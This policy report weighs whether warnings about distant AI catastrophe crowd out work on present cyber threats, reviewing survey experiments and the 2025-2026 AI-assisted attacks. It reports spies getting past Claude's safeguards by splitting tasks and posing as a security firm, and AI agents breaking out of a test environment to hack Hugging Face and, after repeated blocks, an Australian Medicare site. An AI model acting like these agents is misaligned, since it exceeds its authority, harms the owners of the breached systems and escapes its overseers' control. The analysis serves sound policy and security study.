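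The NSRA's older guidance contains a test that officials could adapt to loss of control of AI. It let them include an attack without an estimated probability if there was credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. Bengio and colleagues give three similar conditions for loss of control: the skills to defeat oversight, a tendency to use them, and access to something important. Officials could look for the skills in test results and for the access in records of where companies and agencies have installed AI systems. The tendency would be hardest to judge, because a model that resists shutdown in a laboratory may behave differently elsewhere. Intelligence analysts face a similar difficulty in judging whether an extremist who talks about violence will commit it.

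## Whether attention to distant risks displaces work on present threats

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to distant AI catastrophe reduces attention to present harm. For example, officials who study whether an AI system might escape human control could be working on ransomware instead. The hypothesis is one of the most common objections to official warnings about superintelligence, and researchers have tested only part of it.

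### Three versions of the claim

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that attention to distant risks reduces work on present harm because policymakers' time and expertise are limited, even if nobody stops caring about present harm. A minister can hold only so many meetings, a legislature sits for a limited number of days, and few civil servants understand AI well. Extinction is a dramatic subject that famous scientists warn about, so it tends to attract their attention. Focusing on it can also suit companies and politicians. A company can promise to prevent a future catastrophe at little cost now, while a rule against biased hiring software would affect products it already sells. A politician who neglects a distant danger will probably have left office before anyone finds out.

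A drop in present threats' share of attention can be mistaken for displacement, even when those threats receive more attention than they otherwise would have. Suppose a legislative committee holds two hearings a year on AI, both about cybercrime. Alarm about superintelligence then raises the total to six, three on each subject. Cybercrime's share falls from 100 to 50 percent, but the number of hearings on it rises from two to three.

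The hypothesis that attention to distant risks displaces work on present threats has three versions: the public worries less about present harm, politicians leave it off their agenda, or work on it loses money and staff. Evidence that public worry hasn't fallen does little to refute the claim about money and staff, because people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a government can't spend the same money on both.

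In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in it. The editorial argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru similarly called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

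The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a similar complaint in *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The committee thought the government had adopted too narrow a view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’* reports that the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

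These critics worry about different present harms. Many who share the *Nature* editorial's view are concerned about bias, misinformation and privacy. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that the Lords committee's list of near-term risks began with cyber-attacks and child sexual exploitation material. A security agency could work hard on cyber-attacks and still neglect bias. The committee also wanted the government to give more attention to AI's economic opportunities, so work on present harms competes for attention with growth as well as with distant catastrophe.

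### Two replies from philosophers

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that people who want to set aside a danger to eight billion lives carry a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, and he thinks *Nature* came nowhere near meeting that burden.

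One objection is that anyone could then stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on expert judgment, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Expert judgment helps less when the experts disagree, and he acknowledges that major figures are on both sides.

Even if Price's rule about the burden of proof is right and a distant catastrophe deserves some attention, talk of extinction could still take time away from work on fraud and bias. Price separately argues that splitting the work between rival camps is inefficient, because regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk and decisions made now will limit later ones. That argument is persuasive for a law that will last for decades, but less so for a police unit that investigates deepfake scams.

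Swoboda and colleagues address the effects more directly. They reconstruct the hypothesis as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

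The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm.

The causal claims behind the argument that distant AI risks distract from present threats appear weak. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Technology executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable," which doesn't suggest a strategy of talking only about the future. Politicians have also acted on present harms. California's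 governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They also reject the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may lead people to look at other risks too. They conclude that the hypothesis is "largely unsupported," but allow that some distraction could occur.

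Their reconstruction makes the hypothesis easier to refute than it should be. It combines all four effects into one premise, so the argument fails if any of them is missing, while a real critic needs only one that does enough damage. They also give few examples. Newsom's veto shows that one governor was not distracted, but California's legislature had already spent time on the bill. They show that critics have not proved a causal link, but this doesn't rule one out. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and this is a reason to check their choice of examples but doesn't weaken their logic.

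### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.

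Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

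The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after a correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four would be expected to appear significant by chance even if all of them were false.

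| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the hypothesis held for public concern, the other three rows would show falls. The only fall was in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after the correction.

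Study 3 did not replicate this fall. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, and its published p-value implies a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as Study 2's, but not one a third that size. Study 2 also differed in that half of its participants were British, and each participant rated one statement for each kind of risk instead of all the statements. A small effect, or one confined to Britain, therefore remains possible.

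Regardless of which headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm could kill everyone. The rating scale may partly explain this. Someone who rates mass job losses 9 out of 10 can rate anything worse only one point higher. Britain's top impact score similarly covers both 2,000 deaths and extinction.

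These experiments bear only on the first version of the hypothesis. Participants could raise their ratings of every danger at once, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget. The participants were also members of the public who had just read five headlines, not officials who had spent years working on AI. A senator may believe that fraud matters more than extinction and still spend her one free afternoon on extinction because a Nobel laureate is coming to talk about it.

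### The political agenda

Official documents do not suggest that concern about distant catastrophe has displaced work on cyber-attacks. In 2026 the British government added three cyber-attack scenarios to its public risk register and none about loss of control over AI. The American intelligence agencies published an annual assessment that did not mention superintelligence. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a year after the Lords committee complained about too narrow a view of safety, although the committee may not have influenced the change.

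There is better evidence that bias and privacy now receive less attention. The second *International AI Safety Report* dropped both to concentrate on frontier risks. But those risks include present misuse such as cyber-attacks, so other present harms partly replaced bias and privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations working on it were still receiving funding. This is evidence that attention to AI ethics did not collapse, but the analysis dates from the first year of the public debate and can't show how much more attention AI ethics would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

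In the study of African governments, several leaders who said little about distant risks also said little about present ones. These countries differ from Britain and the United States in too many ways for this to be a real test, but it suggests that officials would not automatically turn to present harms if they stopped discussing distant catastrophe.

### Money and staff

The third version is the hardest to test. A researcher would need several years of budgets and staff lists from the same agency to see whether work on present threats shrank as work on distant ones grew. They would also need a comparable agency that never took up distant risks. Neither Swoboda and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi provide such figures.

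In one recent case, funding for work on distant risks helped address a present threat. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from inside OpenAI's own testing systems. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that mainly study the dangers of more advanced AI, reconstructed what the agents had done. According to Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, the nonprofits spent about $400,000 on AI usage over six days. Fear of future systems had helped build both organizations. But a single case can't establish a pattern, and a cybersecurity firm might have done the job equally well.

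Expertise is a more likely bottleneck than money, because a government can borrow another £27 million for AI research much faster than it can train officials who understand the results.

### Waiting for AGI and thinking too small

Expecting too much of future AI can displace work on present threats, even among people who don't fear AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), Richard Danzig warned American officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the defense establishment partly excused its passivity by saying that AGI would change everything anyway.

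Danzig thinks waiting is especially harmful in cybersecurity, because AI helps both repair and attack software. Whoever adopts a new model first can fix their own systems before others attack them, or hide a means of attack in an opponent's systems. He calls this advantage "significant but perishable." He also doubts that AGI will arrive all at once, since AI has been "spiky," improving quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. An agency that waits for a complete transformation will miss gains that are already available.

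Danzig recalled that in the 1990s, when he was Under Secretary of the Navy, he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, told them that this was a fantasy. Danzig also recalled that some people had once expected nuclear weapons to make strong conventional forces unnecessary.

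In his account, the military alternates between spending on immediate needs, such as munitions for Ukraine, and putting off new technology until a distant future when it will get everything it wants. He said AI calls for planning between these extremes, "month-to-month or year-to-year."

Teddy Collins, who co-hosted the interview, had seen a different problem, in which near-term projects displaced thought about the distant future. Collins spent five years at the AI company DeepMind and then worked in the Biden White House, where he helped write the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. Officials often told him that they understood how important AI was, and then named one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent in the next 18 months. He found this more common than officials waiting for AGI. In his experience, they often overlooked the less likely but transformative possibilities.

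Danzig replied that Collins's complaint was part of the same problem. He is right that both habits let an organization avoid changing much, but they need different remedies. An 18-month plan to speed up one process fits Danzig's timeline and is still what Collins was complaining about. A shorter planning horizon would not help those officials unless someone also made them consider larger changes.

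Both men were describing people they had met, without counting them. The interview is also old for this field. By November 2026, some forecasters expected AI to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. That would put a scenario many had called distant within Danzig's month-to-month or year-to-year horizon. He would probably distrust the forecast, but an agency that plans a year ahead can no longer exclude it just for being too far off.

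Some RAND research already addresses risks that fall between present threats and superintelligence. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, asks why publicly known cyber operations have mostly failed to achieve strategic effects, that is, to change the course of a conflict. He mainly blames a shortage of human experts, which AI could relieve. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, accept that nobody knows exactly when AI will be able to plan and carry out attacks, or how well. They want governments to decide in advance how they will choose a response. A government that did this would be preparing for something worse than today's extortion without taking a position on superintelligence.

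### The Senate briefing of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private, bipartisan briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported the plan a week earlier. The hour-long briefing was to have three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. In his letter to other senators, Sanders pointed to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his former employer, took the dangers seriously.

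Within hours, Rob T. Lee, a cybersecurity specialist, complained that none of the three speakers had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics (reconstructing an attack from evidence) or incident response. He does not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, but he thinks trained investigators should establish what happened and contain the damage when a model deceives its operators or breaks out of a test environment.

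Lee's best argument is that security experts would improve discussion of the distant scenario too. His example is an AI that seizes the internet by taking over huge numbers of computers. In 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and video recorders to make Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day, and the hijacked machines cost them nothing. An AI would also need computing power to think. If it ran on a company's model, the company could log its activity and cut it off. If it ran on its own copy, somebody would have to pay for chips and electricity. An AI could steal the computing power, so the scenario isn't ruled out, but the need for computing power gives investigators something to look for.

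His other test of the doom scenarios, asking who is cashing out their retirement savings, is weaker. He suggests that people who aren't must believe in a better future than they admit. But Hinton had called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable," and someone who accepts that figure still has a 90 percent chance of needing the money.

Senators later discussed present attacks as well. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used a September 30 hearing to promote legislation that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. The hack and the warnings seem to have raised interest in both near and distant dangers, as with the committee that went from two hearings to six. It would be harder to argue that Hawley would have held more hearings on liability if Hinton had not come.

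Proposals to prevent catastrophe also made little progress. A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Semafor reported in early September that Ted Cruz, a Republican, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republican leader John Thune on a narrower bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. By September 29, the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Stalled talks still take up staff time, so they may have displaced work that is less visible than passing a law.

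### Measures that serve both time frames

Governments could avoid much of this competition by choosing measures that reduce both near and distant risks. Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that he wanted an "FDA for AI," after the American agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them. Such a regulator could test whether a model is useful to hackers and whether it tends to evade control. But each would require different tests and experts, so the regulator's staff would still have to choose which risks to prioritize.

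Securing model weights is a more specific example. If a hostile state steals a model's weights, it can remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks. The same security might also stop an AI system from copying itself to outside computers, which is one of the abilities that could contribute to loss of control.

Protecting model weights from theft addresses only some of the present and distant threats. The criminal behind the 2025 extortion campaign misused Claude Code without stealing its weights, so even perfect weight security would not have stopped him. Such security also does not help with models whose developers publish the weights. In the longer term, an AI system that a company uses inside its own networks may do great damage without leaving them. Engineers who design security against outside thieves may also trust the company's own software, which they could not do if the AI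 itself were the thief.

Societal resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, covers more cases. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call it the most neglected defense against AI risks. Tested backups and generators help a hospital whatever caused the damage, so it can prepare without settling the argument about superintelligence. But resilience helps less against an attacker that never stops, and it cannot help against extinction because recovery requires survivors. Among loss-of-control scenarios, it is therefore most useful in the milder ones.

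Other measures help almost entirely with one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning bias and toxic content out of training data, which could reduce present harm without reducing existential risk. Similarly, research on controlling superintelligent systems will do little for someone who has just lost their savings to a scammer.

Even a measure that reduces both present and future harm may not be the best use of money. Suppose £10 million spent on patching software averts 8 units of present harm and 1 of future harm. The same sum averts 4 units of each if spent on securing model weights, or 6 units of future harm alone if spent on control research. Let w be how much a unit of future harm matters compared with a unit of present harm. The three options are then worth 8 + w, 4 + 4w and 6w. Patching is best when w is below 4/3, securing weights when w is between 4/3 and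 2, and research when w is above 2. Securing weights is second best whenever patching or research is best, so two officials who disagree strongly about w might still settle on it as a compromise.

Reducing one risk sometimes increases the other. Danzig wants the government to adopt AI quickly for cyber defense, and an AI agent that can repair thousands of machines overnight would be valuable against present attackers. But the agent would need broad access to important networks, which is one of the three conditions for loss of control. The government could require people to approve each repair, but that would give attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

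## What happens when a forecast cyber threat arrives

A speculative risk becomes a present threat once a full instance of it has occurred. The change is usually gradual, because most forecasts combine several claims, such as that an AI system will gain some ability, that somebody will use it, and that the damage will be large. These claims can come true at different times, or only in part. For instance, the discoveries behind the December 2026 encryption warnings showed an ability before anyone had reported an attack that used it.

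Officials forecast disaster in computer networks decades before AI could add much to the danger, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. AI-assisted attacks then arrived quickly, in 2025 and 2026.

### Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor," a surprise attack on American computers. Two years later the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt wrote that cyberwar was coming. Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, was still warning in 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

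In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied securitization theory to computer networks to study how such warnings persuade people. They described three habits of speech. In "hypersecuritization," speakers warn that an attack on networks would bring down electricity, banking and transport, and finally society itself, although no such cascade has happened. Speakers also appeal to everyday experience, such as a stolen credit card number, which makes the larger danger feel familiar. In "technification," they defer to technical experts, whose judgments outsiders can hardly check. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn that this can make a political choice look like a neutral technical one.

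The main case was Estonia in 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic, and some officials and journalists spoke of the first cyber war. Nobody died, and the websites recovered. The attack was real but much closer to a nuisance than to the collapse of a society. People cited it both as evidence that cyberattacks could cause such a collapse and as evidence that they were a nuisance.

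Sean Lawson compared the doom scenarios with history in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013). Before the Second World War, theorists of air power expected that bombing cities would cause mass panic and bring down governments. The bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet the societies under attack kept functioning. Sociologists who study blackouts and natural disasters also find that people seldom panic and often help one another. Lawson concluded that the scenarios assumed society was far more fragile than it is. He worried that planners who believed them would choose centralized, military control instead of the local resilience that helps people recover.

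The forecasters were right that attackers could do physical and very expensive damage. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists some of the damage. Cyber-attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukrainian businesses in 2017, spread around the world and cost more than $10 billion. Cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year, and the total probably exceeds $1 trillion including indirect costs such as security spending.

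The forecasters were mostly wrong about the form of the danger. They expected a sudden attack by an enemy state, but most of the losses came from continual theft and extortion. In British terms, they predicted an acute risk and got something closer to a chronic one. Someone watching for an attack like Pearl Harbor could have missed a trillion dollars of damage because it was spread across many smaller incidents.

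Many experts also expected a sweeping cyber offensive to play a decisive part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Withers finds that cyber-attacks played a fairly modest one. Like Sulmeyer, he blames a shortage of labor that AI could relieve, since a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. If they are right, the failure of past forecasts is a poor guide to the future. But Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many scholars instead point to the small and reversible effects of cyber-attacks. Using AI to speed up attacks would matter less if victims could still restore everything from backups.

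The warnings may also have helped prevent what they described. Ukraine spent years improving its defenses after the attacks on its grid. But anyone can explain a failed forecast this way, so a forecaster who does should be able to name the attacks that the preparations stopped.

### Whether AI alarm repeats cyber-war alarm

*AI and Cyber*, Tom Johansmeyer's 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that alarm about AI is following the same path as earlier alarm about cyber war. Johansmeyer recalls that the scholar Thomas Rid answered the 1990s predictions of cyber war by arguing that it had never happened and probably never would, but the fear persisted. He thinks that securitizing AI, or treating it as a security threat, too early could cause needless escalation, especially if states rely on deterrence, and that it competes for attention with Russia, climate change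 and other dangers. He calls for a "relative de-securitisation" of AI within cyber security.

Decades of exaggerated warnings are a good reason to demand evidence from the next person who predicts catastrophe, but they don't show what AI systems can do. Rid's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of war, which requires potentially lethal force. Under that definition, NotPetya could do $10 billion of damage and still not count as war.

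Johansmeyer's most useful observation is that writers on AI and cyber security rely on words such as "could" and "may," which he takes as a sign that they lack experience to draw on. This is a fair test because it could give either result. When he applied it, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, most statements about AI-run attacks were conditional. He also quoted the researcher James Lewis, who wrote that cyber catastrophe remains "entirely imaginary" as analysis, and Johansmeyer thought AI was unlikely to change that. By the end of that year, Anthropic had described two serious campaigns in the past tense.

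### The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

Experts had long predicted that AI would let a single criminal do the work of a team, and the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 largely confirmed their prediction. The criminal used Claude Code at nearly every stage and let it make some tactical decisions, such as which files to steal. He chose the goal and gave it standing instructions about his preferred methods.

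The damage was small by the standards of cybercrime. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of NotPetya. This excludes the harm to people whose medical or financial records the criminal stole. Still, the ratio of damage to effort alarmed security officials because many other criminals could copy the method.

Withers published his paper the following month. He wrote that future AI systems might carry out a cyber-attack "from start to finish, without human involvement," but that existing systems had only "nascent" abilities to do so. That same month, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was already close to his forecast. The company reported it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

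The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The spies got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

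That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. A spy who picks the target and approves the theft may do a tenth of the work and still make all the important decisions. Claude also slowed the operation by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic gave no estimate of the damage, which is hard to measure when the loss is a secret, and it published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its account. The company had mixed incentives, since the report was embarrassing but also advertised its product's capabilities.

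The espionage campaign therefore fulfilled part of the forecast. AI did most of the labor that Withers had called the bottleneck, but people still directed it, and nothing suggests the operation changed the outcome of any conflict.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a target no person had chosen. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the models to practice "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" inside a supposedly isolated test, with reduced guardrails. The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently because it held information that would help them complete the test. Since OpenAI had set them this kind of work, the case is better evidence of skill than of a tendency to break rules.

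### The surge in recorded software flaws

Government agencies also predicted that AI would find software flaws faster than people could fix them. In June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, according to Cyber Daily. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that an Australian government advisory told departments to expect a "vulnerability storm" and attacks that took hours instead of days.

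The forecast surge in security flaws arrived in 2026. Clubic reported that November, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded by the middle of the month, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

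The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled because the total grew. In 2025 there were fewer than 50,000 flaws, so fewer than 700 were exploited. In 2026 there were 100,000, so the figure was 1,400. If all the extra flaws had been too trivial to exploit, the share would have fallen to about 0.7 percent. The comparison is rough, because investigators often don't learn that a flaw has been exploited until long after it was recorded.

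These figures count discovered software flaws, not attacks. The flaws existed before anyone found them, and finders often report them so that the maker can fix them. More records can therefore lead to safer software, but they can also help attackers, who read the same announcements and look for unpatched machines.

The repairs also cause disruption. In October 2026, researchers who were trying to help used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the public lost access to several Australian government sites that went offline for urgent patching.

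The Australian advisory said that departments did not need the most advanced AI models to stay safe and should fix long-neglected basics first. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, later said that Australia should use AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do," which is close to Danzig's advice to the American government. The two positions are compatible, but the order matters, because a department that takes months to install a patch gains little from finding more flaws.

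### Whether attackers or defenders gain

In June 2026, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, assessed whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders. Their experts expected it to favor attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack requires. In the longer term, it could favor defenders who find flaws, patch them and watch for intruders in one continuous process. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes one of the experts, Paul England, as saying that the task was to "shorten the interval between these two regimes."

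The evidence fits the near-term half of this assessment. In both campaigns of 2025, AI saved the attackers a great deal of labor, and the number of exploited flaws then rose. The long-term half is a forecast full of the conditional words that Johansmeyer distrusts, and his test applies to hopeful predictions as well as frightening ones. The experts said the defenders' advantage would depend on investment and coordination, and they warned that AI's cyber abilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

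Cost is one reason to doubt that things will turn out well for defenders. Withers points out that the best AI systems are expensive to run, and that a defender has to protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in. If a thorough AI check of one program cost $10,000, a hospital group with 500 programs would have to pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker could check ten that looked weak for $100,000.

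But defenders can split the cost of the checks. If 1,000 organizations that use the same 500 programs do so, each pays $5,000. They would still have to install the patches, which depends more on staff and habits than on AI.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. When Claude reported passwords that didn't work, the spies lost a little time. A comparable mistake by a hospital's AI repair agent might shut down equipment that patients needed, so a careful hospital will let its agent do less than an attacker would let theirs do.

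Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how AI would affect each. He found no single answer, because AI will strengthen some arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. The answer also differs between targets. In the same year, a large technology company with its own security staff might become safer while a small clinic became less safe. A minister who reads only the national average could then conclude that the forecast threat has not arrived, even though it has already reached clinics.

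### The Medicare portal breach

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI researchers had one of their AI agents look up public spending on medicine, and it ended up breaking into an Australian government website. The site belongs to Services Australia and publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server through a public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's code and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that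 the agent had seen anyone's personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, about eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australians, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of it four days later. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security said the delay was the main lesson. He argued that if OpenAI could not see what its own agent was doing, other organizations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor their agents as they run.

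The breach was a present threat, since somebody's software had broken into a government computer. It was also a small, real-world case of a danger that researchers had seen mainly in laboratories, in which an AI system gets around a barrier to finish its task.

### How officials and critics classified the breach

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was about a "security vulnerability," which drew attention to a flaw in the website. A spokesperson later drew attention to a fault in the agent, saying that the company had found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity," meaning behavior that its developers had not intended.

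Prime Minister Anthony Albanese focused on the agent's behavior. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on September 24, he said that the website had repeatedly blocked the agent, that it "didn't accept no for an answer," and that "humans must remain in control." Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that his office's November announcement called it "a rogue AI agent." The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) described it as the first AI agent known to have hacked a government website.

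Netragard's *OpenAI's Australian Medicare Breach* (2026) disputes that the AI went rogue. It attributes the breach to the website's weak security and OpenAI's "sloppy harness" (a harness is the software that runs a model and limits what it can do). Other critics saw the breach as a possible corporate crime and called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, as Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports.

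Netragard is probably right that a well-built website or a stricter harness would have prevented the breach, but the agent still acted outside its authority. An employee who climbs through an open window into a locked office has exceeded their authority, even if someone else should have closed the window. "Rogue" goes too far, because it suggests that the agent had turned against its operators. As far as anyone has reported, it was still working on the question that OpenAI's researchers had given it.

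The choice of category affected the government's response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had tested their procedures against malicious hackers and had not designed them for "novel incidents of this kind." Because officials were unsure whether the breach was novel, they did not consider its wider implications early. Services Australia had received an email about a vulnerability, so its staff checked the vulnerability and began to fix it. That was a sensible way to treat a website vulnerability, but it did not explain why an AI system had exploited it.

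The July response to the Hugging Face attack had already shown the same habit. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, presented the attack as a demonstration of "advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques." The phrase describes how the models got in but omits that they did so without being asked.

The review recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports covering both "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents." Under such a rule, a company would not have to decide which kind of event had occurred before reporting it. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

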